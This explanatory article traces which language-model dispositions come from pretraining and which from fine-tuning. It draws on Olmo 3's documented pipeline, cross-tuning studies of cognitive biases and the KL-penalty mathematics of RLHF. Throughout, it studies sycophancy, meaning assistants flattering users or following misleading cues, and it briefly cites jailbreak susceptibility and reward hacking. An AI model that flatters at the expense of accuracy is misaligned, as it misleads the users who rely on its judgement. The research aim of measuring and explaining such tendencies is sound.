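# Which model dispositions are fixed by pretraining and which change with fine-tuning

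## What does it mean to say that a disposition is fixed by pretraining?

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a given text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in two broad phases. In the first and much longer phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. In the second, fine-tuning, which many researchers call post-training, developers train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests.

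A finished assistant has abilities, such as writing Python, and dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations. One assistant may agree with whatever its user believes, while another hedges every answer or writes about its own shutdown as a person would write about dying. Researchers disagree about where these tendencies come from. Some dispositions may arise in pretraining and survive whatever the developer does next, and people call these "fixed by pretraining". Others may depend on the data and methods the developer chose for fine-tuning. Both "fixed" and "disposition" can mean several things in practice, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether one of its dispositions is fixed.

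### The stages of training

Most modern models go through what *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes as a "quasi-standard" pipeline: pretraining, training on written-out replies and training on preferences. Some developers add further stages. A recipe is the data, methods and order of stages that a developer uses for fine-tuning.

Few developers publish their full training process. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does so for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for one family of these models, including the training data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive points in training). The family has a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The smaller one is a good worked example.

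Pretraining uses ordinary documents that no one has labelled as good or bad behaviour. In Olmo 3, about 76% of the tokens come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token in a passage more probable. The Olmo 3 team removed spam, adult sites and non-English pages, then ranked the remaining pages with a quality classifier. The classifier's examples of good text included collections of chatbot conversations, and the highest-scoring pages appear up to seven times in the final mix. This selection therefore introduces a mild preference for text that resembles a helpful answer before anyone has trained the model as an assistant.

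Midtraining keeps pretraining's objective but switches to a selected mix of documents. For Olmo 3, roughly a fifth of this mix is mathematics and another fifth is code. About 8% consists of "thinking traces", in which other language models reason through a problem step by step, and 6% consists of instructions with replies. The instruction data includes more than a billion tokens of conversations from the fine-tuning data of an earlier assistant, Tülu 3. The team removed the markers that separate speakers and joined the turns with blank lines. Olmo 3 is then trained on long documents, with two thirds of the tokens in this phase drawn from the midtraining mix. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Pretraining* that it is debatable whether midtraining is a separate stage. It makes up the final 10% of training before fine-tuning in their models, but less than 2% in Olmo 3.

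Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any text, in any voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how to get a rudimentary assistant from a base model without more training, by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, perhaps after some sample conversations, and having the model write the assistant's next line. That character, the Assistant, is one of the many personas (characters with traits and aims) that a base model can write as.

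Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations that contain the desired replies. The model still predicts tokens, but only the reply tokens count toward the loss. Other language models, including GPT-4.1, wrote many of the replies in Olmo 3's SFT data, so SFT can pass an older assistant's habits to a new one. Unusually, Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, went through a long round of SFT on reasoning traces before a much shorter one on direct replies.

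Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Olmo 3 was trained with DPO, without human comparisons. In many pairs, the reply from a large model is marked as better than the reply from a very small model. In others, GPT-4.1 judges which reply is better.

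The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on checkable tasks. The model writes several attempts at a problem and a program scores them. If three of eight attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.375. Each correct attempt is 0.625 above the average and each wrong one is 0.375 below it, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight earn the same score, they provide no training signal, and the Olmo team discards the group. The method can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces some of the time. However, close to 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts in the pool for Instruct are general chat rather than strictly checkable tasks. Another language model grades the responses to these prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, so this stage can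 change an assistant's manner as well as its problem-solving.

| Stage (Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B) | One training example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A web page, a paper or a file of code | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | A worked problem, a quiz question or a plain-text chat | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-document training | A long scientific PDF, or more midtraining data | 50 billion tokens |
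| SFT on reasoning traces | A question, a long chain of reasoning and an answer | 45.4 billion tokens |
| SFT on direct replies | A request and a reply | 3.4 billion tokens |
| Preference optimization | A request with a better and a worse reply | 260,000 pairs |
| RLVR | A problem with eight scored attempts | 450 steps, about 230,000 attempts |

The two rounds of SFT together use less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining. That share is a poor measure of their influence, because fine-tuning comes last and concentrates on the situation in which people use the assistant. Even the base model has trained on a good deal of assistant conversation, so a tendency it shows need not come from what humans wrote on the web.

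### Representation, ability and tendency

A model that has learned to predict novels and letters will have a representation of flattery, meaning some internal pattern of activity that differs between flattering passages and blunt ones. Researchers often locate such a representation as a direction, a line in the model's internal activation space along which a behaviour or trait varies. When the trait belongs to a persona, they call the direction a persona vector. A model needs a representation like this to predict what a courtier in a play will say next, and we can't infer from it how the Assistant treats users.

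A model can also have the ability to flatter without the disposition to do so. A capable model will write a fawning letter to a duke if asked, even if it never flatters anyone unprompted.

A disposition is a tendency that a model shows without being asked to. Suppose a user wants an honest opinion of a mediocre poem and the model praises it. If the model responds this way across many poems, business plans and political views, rather than just once, it has a disposition towards sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

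Confusing what a model represents or can do with what it tends to do leads to bad inferences about both pretraining and fine-tuning. Finding a direction for flattery in a base model shows that the model can tell flattery from criticism, not that pretraining made the assistant sycophantic. Similarly, an assistant that no longer flatters after fine-tuning may still have the representation of flattery and the ability to flatter. Marks and colleagues describe how researchers can induce sarcasm in the Assistant by artificially activating an internal feature that is otherwise active on sarcastic human writing. This establishes a causal link between representation and behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the Assistant is sarcastic without the intervention. Yang and colleagues measure sycophantic behaviour at each checkpoint and extract the internal direction separately.

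A language model always writes in response to some input, so "unprompted" means that nothing in the input requests the behaviour. The distinction is not always clear, because a user who mentions how proud they are of a poem is hinting at the answer they would like, and sycophancy matters in exactly such cases. It is therefore sensible to treat a tendency as a rate over a stated range of situations, and to expect a different rate if the range changes.

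The difficulty is worse with base models because they have no default character. A base model will continue a forum quarrel with insults and a polite assistant's transcript with polite replies, so any claim about its dispositions has to name the persona. Tice and colleagues define a base model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws on when prompted to act as a particular persona. The most important persona is the AI assistant, whose alignment prior is the mix of good and bad conduct that fine-tuning starts from.

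### Three senses of "fixed"

"Fixed by pretraining" can describe a disposition's origin. In this sense, the disposition is *present in the base model*, which already shows it when set up as an assistant, before any fine-tuning.

A disposition can be *stable across recipes*, meaning that it comes out much the same when developers fine-tune the same base model in different ways. Olmo 3 allows this comparison because Instruct, the reasoning model Think, and the RL-Zero models all come from one base model. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or preference optimization.

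A disposition can also be fixed in the sense that it is *hard to change on purpose*. Removing it may take a great deal of data or damage something else in the model, or the disposition may return with further training. How hard it is to change depends on the resources the developer is willing to use.

A disposition can be present in the base model and still be easy to change. For example, a base model pretrained mostly on English text, with a fair amount of German, would tend to write English before any fine-tuning. That tendency would also survive most fine-tuning recipes, but only because most of them use English replies. Ettinger and colleagues had to protect it. The reasoning traces they collected from other models sometimes contained Chinese, so they removed every reply in which Chinese characters made up 5% or more, to keep Think writing in English. A developer who wanted the model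 to write German could train it on German replies, and may not even need those. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of a single statement, that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote German, although it had never trained on an example of Pangolin doing so.

Olmo 3 itself would be a harder case because its language filter removed most of the German from its pretraining data. A developer who wanted fluent German would face a missing ability, which calls for a different remedy than a tendency that is hard to change.

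Unlike the use of English, a preference for bulleted lists plausibly isn't fixed by pretraining. The ability to write lists comes from pretraining, since web pages are full of them, but a base model continuing a casual conversation probably wouldn't use bullet points. The habit could still appear across many fine-tuning recipes because developers use similar judges and benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues remark that popular chat benchmarks reward a style they don't love themselves, and that a small lab has good reason to go along with it. A habit's stability across recipes is therefore weak evidence that it comes from pretraining, unless the recipes differ in ways that could affect the habit.

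How much a trait varies across fine-tuning recipes is also weak evidence of how hard it is to control. A trait may survive twenty recipes because no developer tried to alter it, and a trait that shifts with every recipe may still be hard to set at the level a developer wants.

### Why it matters when a trait is set

Alignment training, the part of training meant to give an assistant acceptable aims and conduct, usually begins only after the base model is complete. Tice and colleagues point out that pretraining accounts for most of the computation and data, and infer that "early-acquired tendencies may be difficult to overwrite". This is a hypothesis, which the size of a stage doesn't prove. If it holds, alignment training has to work around the tendencies the model already has. It might teach the Assistant to behave well in situations that the training examples cover, while the older tendencies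 still shape its behavior elsewhere. The concern is greater if fine-tuning is superficial, as some researchers hold, or if it mostly selects and refines a character that pretraining supplied, which is the central idea of the persona selection model.

Pretraining also takes much longer to redo than fine-tuning. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, training the base model took about 47 days on a large cluster, while fine-tuning the first Think model took about nine. A developer who dislikes some tendency can rerun fine-tuning several times and compare the results. Changing the pretraining data means deciding what to alter before there is an assistant to examine, then waiting weeks to see the effect. Midtraining the same model took about a day and a half. A trait that enters during midtraining is therefore much faster to revisit than one that builds up over six trillion tokens of pretraining,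 even though both count as present in the base model.

The answer also affects who should fix a problem such as sycophancy. Yang and colleagues observe that the usual account attributes sycophancy to training on human preferences, and so traces it to what users like. If it instead comes from earlier data, the developers who selected that data are responsible, and collecting better preference ratings would not remove the cause.

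## How can a disposition be traced to a stage of training?

To show that a stage of training causes a disposition, a researcher has to change that stage, keep the rest of training the same and see whether the disposition changes. Researchers can rarely do this in full because training is expensive and developers keep details of it secret, so they rely on four designs: measuring the checkpoints along one pipeline, cross-tuning (fine-tuning each of several base models on each of several datasets), pretraining models on altered data, and testing whether an internal direction found in a base model still works after fine-tuning.

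### Why finished assistants are a poor guide

The easiest comparison, between assistants from different companies, can't show which stage of training produced a disposition, because the assistants differ in pretraining data, size, architecture, fine-tuning data and fine-tuning method. If one company's assistant flatters more than another's, any of these differences could be the cause.

Comparing more models only partly helps to trace a disposition to a stage of training. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 openly available models which of two objects was more like a third, collecting 35,000 judgements from each. They then used regression to test which model properties predicted human-like judgements, and instruction tuning was among the strongest predictors. But the regression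 could adjust only for the properties it included, such as size and context length, and it did not include the content of the training data. The properties were not assigned at random either, so the developers who fine-tuned their models may also have built better base models.

Comparing a company's assistant with its own base model is better because both have the same pretraining. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) makes this comparison for models that stand in for human annotators. The fine-tuned models gave more consistent answers than their base models but were further off on average. The paper calls this "soft evidence", since a more decisive test would hold pretraining fixed and try many fine-tuning recipes.

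### Checkpoints along one pipeline

If the developer has published checkpoints from each stage of training, a researcher can measure a tendency after every stage. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, used the checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to study a simple tendency, repeating the same answer when many would do. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model gave "monarch" all 30 times it was asked to choose a random popular butterfly. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of samples.

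They then put each question into 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The model chose the monarch in 93% of them and 42 in only 13%. Multiplying this rate by the rate for the original question gives a depth score, which is 0.93 for the monarch and about 0.09 for 42. Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if the model gives its favourite answer to the original question more than 65% of the time and the depth score is above 0.40. They call it shallow if the model gives that answer just as often but the score is lower.

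Across 4,442 such questions, the base model had deep preferences on 9.8% and shallow ones on 8.0%. These shares rose to 10.8% and 25.0% after SFT, and to 12.6% and 38.9% after the final reinforcement learning stage. Deep preferences therefore became only slightly more common after pretraining, while shallow ones became almost five times as common.

The percentage could stay steady even if the preferences themselves changed, so Vo and colleagues compared the favourite answers of the SFT model and the base model. The two models agreed on 62.3% of questions among the deepest preferences (scores above 0.8) and 20.7% among the shallowest. Deep preferences are therefore more often inherited, but more than a third of the deepest ones had a different answer before SFT.

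This design can show when a tendency appeared in the one training pipeline studied, but not whether it would have survived a different one.

### Separating the base model from the dataset

Cross-tuning adds the missing combinations. Take two base models, A and B, and two fine-tuning datasets, 1 and 2. Train all four pairings and measure how often each resulting model flatters its user. The scores here are invented:

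| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Base B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A two-factor model splits each score into five parts:

score = mean + base-model effect + dataset effect + interaction + seed noise

The mean of the four scores is 0.20. Base A averages 0.35 and base B averages 0.05, so the difference due to the base model is 0.30. Dataset 1 averages 0.25 and dataset 2 averages 0.15, so the difference due to the dataset is 0.10. Base A is 0.15 above the mean and dataset 1 is 0.05 above it, and adding both to the mean gives the 0.40 in the first cell. The interaction is zero because dataset 1 raises the scores of both base models by the same amount.

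Now suppose that A tuned on dataset 1 and B tuned on dataset 2 are the only models on the market. An outsider sees 0.40 for the first and 0.00 for the second. The gap is the sum of the two effects, and the outsider can't tell from these two numbers how much each effect contributed.

The dataset and the base model interact when the dataset's effect depends on the base model. If base B instead scored 0.00 on dataset 1 and 0.10 on dataset 2, then dataset 1 would make A flatter more and B flatter less than dataset 2 would. The average dataset effect would be zero, even though the choice of dataset changed both models.

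Seed noise is the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples. With a single run per pairing, a researcher can't tell interaction from seed noise. Suppose there are three runs per pairing, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each row or column average then comes from six runs, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.10 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 0.06. The base-model effect of 0.30 would be about five standard errors from zero. The dataset effect of 0.10 would be less than two standard errors from zero, too close to be confident that the effect exists.

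The estimates also depend on which base models and datasets are in the grid. Two similar datasets will produce a small dataset effect, even if a third could have removed the behaviour. The base-model effect reflects all the differences between the base models, including architecture and size as well as pretraining data.

### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) introduced cross-tuning to find the source of cognitive biases in language models. Cognitive biases are systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists have documented in people. One is the framing effect, where a treatment with a "90% survival rate" seems better than one with a "10% mortality rate".

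The base models were OLMo-7B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B. The datasets were Flan, which turns more than a thousand language tasks into single questions and answers, and Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations with an assistant. T5's developers had originally tuned it on Flan, while OLMo's had used Tulu-2, and the two tuned models scored in opposite directions on some biases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. If the datasets caused this difference, tuning each base model on the other's dataset should reverse it.

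Itzhak and colleagues trained each of the four pairings with three seeds, making twelve models, and measured 32 biases in each model. For 30 of the biases, they used a benchmark with 1,000 cases per bias, each with a neutral and a loaded version. In an anchoring case, the neutral version is a question to a manager about what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The loaded version adds an earlier question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the loaded version shifted the model's answers in the direction expected of a person.

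Each model then has a list of 32 scores. Comparing silhouette scores for the two groupings shows whether these lists are more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same dataset. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no separation.

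Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by base model did significantly better than shuffled labels. When Itzhak and colleagues used a separate score for each scenario, about 6,000 per model, the silhouettes were 0.066 by base model and 0.034 by dataset. Both were significant, so the dataset also had an effect, but a weaker one.

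They repeated the analysis on six models that other teams had already fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by dataset. This agrees with the main result, but six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the best-scoring split would match the base models by chance one time in ten.

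These silhouettes are all small, which means that the groups overlap a good deal. In the main experiment, models with different bases were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same base, and for datasets the figure was about 4%. A low silhouette doesn't mean that the base model is unimportant, because seed noise in 32 separate scores pushes every silhouette towards zero. A silhouette also can't be read as the share of a bias that comes from pretraining.

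Itzhak and colleagues publish scores for each seed, so the two-factor model can be applied to individual biases. The results differ widely from one bias to another. In the table, the base-model effect is OLMo minus T5, the dataset effect is Tulu-2 minus Flan, and each cell is an average over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Base-model effect | Dataset effect |
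|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.24 |

The framing effect and belief bias depend almost entirely on the base model. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, depends on the fine-tuning dataset. All six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored above zero on it, and none of the six tuned on Flan scored above 0.01. A few exceptions among 32 biases could arise by chance, but this one is a reason not to extend the general finding to every bias. Other biases are too noisy to attribute to either source. For example, OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias across its three seeds.

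A more serious limit is that the team fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. These changes saved computation and still recovered at least 85% of the original fine-tuning's gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but they recovered much less of some biases. T5 scored −0.03 on belief bias before fine-tuning and 0.50 after its developers' full fine-tuning on Flan, but only 0.10 on average in the team's own runs on Flan. Its in-group bias was 0.90 after the developers' fine-tuning and 0.19 in the team's runs. The experiment therefore probably understates how much a dataset can change a model's biases. Results from the Llama-2 and Mistral models partly address this concern, because their makers used full fine-tuning and the base model still mattered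 more.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that a model's overall pattern of biases depends more on which of two base models it started from than on which of two general-purpose datasets it was fine-tuned on. Neither dataset was meant to reduce any of the biases, so the experiment doesn't show how hard the biases are to change on purpose.

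Later experiments on other behaviours have tended to vary either the base model or the fine-tuning recipe, but not both. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) finds that models fine-tuned from the same base model by different routes give way to users on different questions. This is good evidence that the recipe matters, but a study with one base model can't compare the recipe's effect with the base model's. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models from 25 pretraining corpora, with three pretraining seeds and two fine-tuning seeds each. They attributed 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked to the corpus, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the fine-tuning seed. A grid with only one pretraining run per base model, like the OLMo and T5 one, would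 count the variation from the pretraining run as part of the base-model effect.

### Changing the pretraining data

The only way to isolate the effect of pretraining content is to alter that content and keep everything else the same, including the fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues did this by pretraining models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. If the finished models differ by more than models that vary only in random seed, the altered text caused the difference. Such an experiment shows that the text *can* produce a disposition, but not whether the much smaller amount of similar text in an ordinary corpus is why ordinary models have it.

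Some researchers alter only the end of pretraining to save computation. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or discussions of harmful requests with critiques of unsafe answers. All six then went through identical SFT and DPO.

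After SFT, the copy whose earlier training ended on safety text refused harmful requests about as often as the copy whose earlier training ended on web text. DPO on general preference data then reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy, so the safety text's effect on refusals became visible only after DPO.

A researcher who relies on checkpoints alone can misattribute a change in behaviour, because the stage at which it appears isn't necessarily the only stage responsible. Someone who measured only the web copy would see refusals fall during DPO and attribute the whole drop to DPO, when part of it depended on the text the model was trained on before SFT.

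Lu and colleagues found that the safety text protected refusals only if it came last, and that the protection almost disappeared when the 500 million tokens were a tiny fraction of the training before them. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so the size of the effect in this experiment is a poor guide to its size in those models.

### Following an internal direction

The fourth design uses the model's internal activations. A researcher runs the base model on text that shows a trait and on text that doesn't, and takes the difference between the average activations as the direction for that trait. Adding this direction to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generates text should strengthen the trait. Persona vectors are the best-known use of the method. If the trait does get stronger, the fine-tuned model still uses a representation that pretraining built, though this doesn't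 show how often the trait appears unprompted.

Comparing how strongly the same components act before and after fine-tuning is more informative. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another, in Llama-3.1-8B. Some heads already carried a user's stated opinion towards the answer in the base model. Fine-tuning more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early ones, from 0.051 to 0.116, and left the heads that retrieve the correct answer almost unchanged. In this case, the mechanism comes from pretraining and much of its strength comes from fine-tuning, so the behaviour can't be traced to a single stage.

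Models that behave similarly may use different mechanisms. In *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), two models fine-tuned to produce identical outputs came to depend on their earlier layers to different degrees, so locating a behaviour in the network isn't enough to show how fine-tuning produced it. A failed test is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning may have moved a direction that already existed.

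### The trouble with testing base models

Many of these comparisons need a score for the base model, but base models are awkward to test, and the choice of prompt format alone can reverse a conclusion.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how five base models and the assistants made from them answer multiple-choice questions. Some prompts contained a misleading cue, such as a remark that the answer is C. Each base model received exactly the same chat-formatted prompts as its assistant, which seems the fairest comparison. The Llama-3.1-8B base model switched from the right answer to the suggested wrong one in 11 cases, and its assistant did so in about 5,950. Three other model families showed a similar gap, and the paper concludes that alignment training was largely responsible for the susceptibility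 to misleading cues.

A few months later, three members of the same team showed in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) that this kind of comparison misleads. Four of six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format even without a cue, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. In plain text, base models often followed the cues. In the chat-format comparison, fine-tuning appeared to make four models more suggestible. When the base and fine-tuned versions were both tested in plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four.

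The same team then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the fine-tuned model followed cues at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. None of the 200 examples rewarded agreement, so they presumably taught the model the habit of answering questions in that format, and the suggestibility appeared alongside that habit.

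Plain-text prompts also have problems. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement* had to reword the cue "I believe the answer is…" for the base model, because a base model does not reliably interpret "I" as the user. Putting sample conversations before the question can change the behavior being measured. On questions where a fine-tuned model followed the cue, eight unrelated turns of dialogue raised the Llama base model's rate of following it from 0.22 to 0.69.

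Ability scores are just as sensitive to the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* that a Llama model's accuracy at naming antonyms could vary fourfold with the prompt's wording and style. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that base models beat their fine-tuned versions on school mathematics problems when the prompt had no worked examples. The fine-tuned versions caught up only when the prompt included them. A difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version is more credible if it holds across several prompt formats.

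Base models also ramble, repeat themselves and continue the user's side of the conversation. Researchers usually discard such replies before scoring, and this can change the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a base model gives 100 replies, of which 60 are incoherent and 20 of the other 40 are sycophantic. Its rate of sycophancy is 20% of all replies or 50% of the coherent ones. If its fine-tuned version gives 100 coherent replies and 50 are sycophantic, then fine-tuning more than doubled sycophancy by the first measure and left it unchanged by the second. The discarded replies are also unlikely to be a random sample, because a base model tends to stay coherent on prompts that resemble its training text. Researchers should at least report how many replies they dropped from each model.

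With multiple-choice questions, a researcher can avoid incoherent replies by comparing the probabilities of the option letters instead of having the model write an answer. Gupta and colleagues found that the most probable letter matched the written answer on 94% to 100% of prompts for fine-tuned models, but usually on 60% to 93% for base models prompted in plain text. The match was 56% for one small base model that often began its answer with a blank line. OLMo 2's increase in cue-following after fine-tuning was statistically significant when the researchers scored the letters, but not when they scored the written answers.

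Assistant-written text in the pretraining data can also distort the comparison. In the earlier study of misleading cues, the one exception was the base model of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, which gave in about 5,580 times, more often than its assistant. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. This may explain the result, but Gupta and colleagues had no way to test it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related problem with Qwen base models, whose scores on some benchmarks rose even when researchers trained them with random rewards. The likely reason is that the pretraining data contained material very close to the test questions, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the data.

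Openly documented models make the problem easier to handle but don't remove it. Olmo 3's midtraining mix included assistant conversations, so some of the deep preferences that Vo and colleagues trace to pretraining could have come from other chatbots. Testing a checkpoint from before midtraining would exclude that source, but not the chatbot text already on the web when the Allen Institute collected its pages.

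## Why would pretraining limit what fine-tuning can do?

Fine-tuning begins with a model that already gives some probability to every possible reply. There are two main accounts of why this starting point should limit the result. One comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, where developers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting probabilities. The other is the persona selection model, a theory that fine-tuning selects and refines a character the model learned to write in pretraining.

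### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Reinforcement learning on its own does nothing to preserve the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if the only goal is the highest average reward, the ideal model gives the single best-scoring reply every time. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty. For each prompt x, training looks for the model π that maximizes

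average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before this training, and r(x,y) is the reward for the reply. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models differ. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over replies written by the model in training, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. The positive number β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given increase in KL divergence.

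*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Treat the probability of each reply as a separate variable, and require the probabilities to sum to 1. At the best point, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total, so the derivative r(x,y) − β·(log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + 1) must be the same for every reply. Solving for π gives

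π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where π* is the ideal model and ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, compute the right-hand side for every reply and divide by the total. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Control theorists had found the same form by 2007, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

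Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes the total and leaves the odds form, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to study reward hacking in diffusion models:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp([r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]/β)

The same equation holds for two groups of replies, such as flattering and frank ones, if all the replies within each group earn the same reward. Otherwise, a few replies with exceptionally high rewards can dominate their group. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where they use the formula to work out when RLHF increases sycophancy.

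Suppose flattering replies receive 5β more reward than frank ones. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model flatters 1% of the time, its odds are 1 to 99. Training raises them to about 1.5 to 1, so the trained model flatters about 60% of the time. If the reference model flatters once in a million replies, the same reward difference raises the rate to only about 0.015%.

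| Starting probability | Advantage of 5β | Advantage of 10β | Advantage of 15β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |

Each tenfold drop in a behaviour's starting probability adds 2.3β to the reward needed to overcome its rarity. With enough reward, fine-tuning can therefore reach any behaviour whose starting probability is above zero. *SAGE* (2026) argues that overcoming this rarity is often impractical in RLVR, and that good lines of reasoning stay out of reach if the reference model seldom samples them.

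### Where the formula stops applying

The limit depends heavily on β, which sets the strength of the penalty. When a program scores answers as 0 or 1, the largest possible advantage is 1, which equals 5β only if β is 0.2. If β is 0.01, the same advantage is 100β, and the multiplier e¹⁰⁰ would outweigh almost any starting probability, however small. Most practical methods include a penalty, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But a penalty with β at 0.01 does little to keep the ideal solution near the starting model, and omitting the penalty removes the limit from the formula.

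Even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, training may stay close to it because training rarely runs long enough to reach the ideal solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an experiment that compared such a penalty with stopping early. At the same distance from the starting model, the penalty produced a higher score from the reward model but no improvement in true quality.

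Rarity also matters, even with a weaker penalty, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. The last stage of training for Olmo 3 Instruct used about 230,000 attempts. In a run of that size, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts would turn up about 2,300 times. One that occurs once in a million attempts would have about a one-in-five chance of turning up at all, assuming its probability didn't change during the run.

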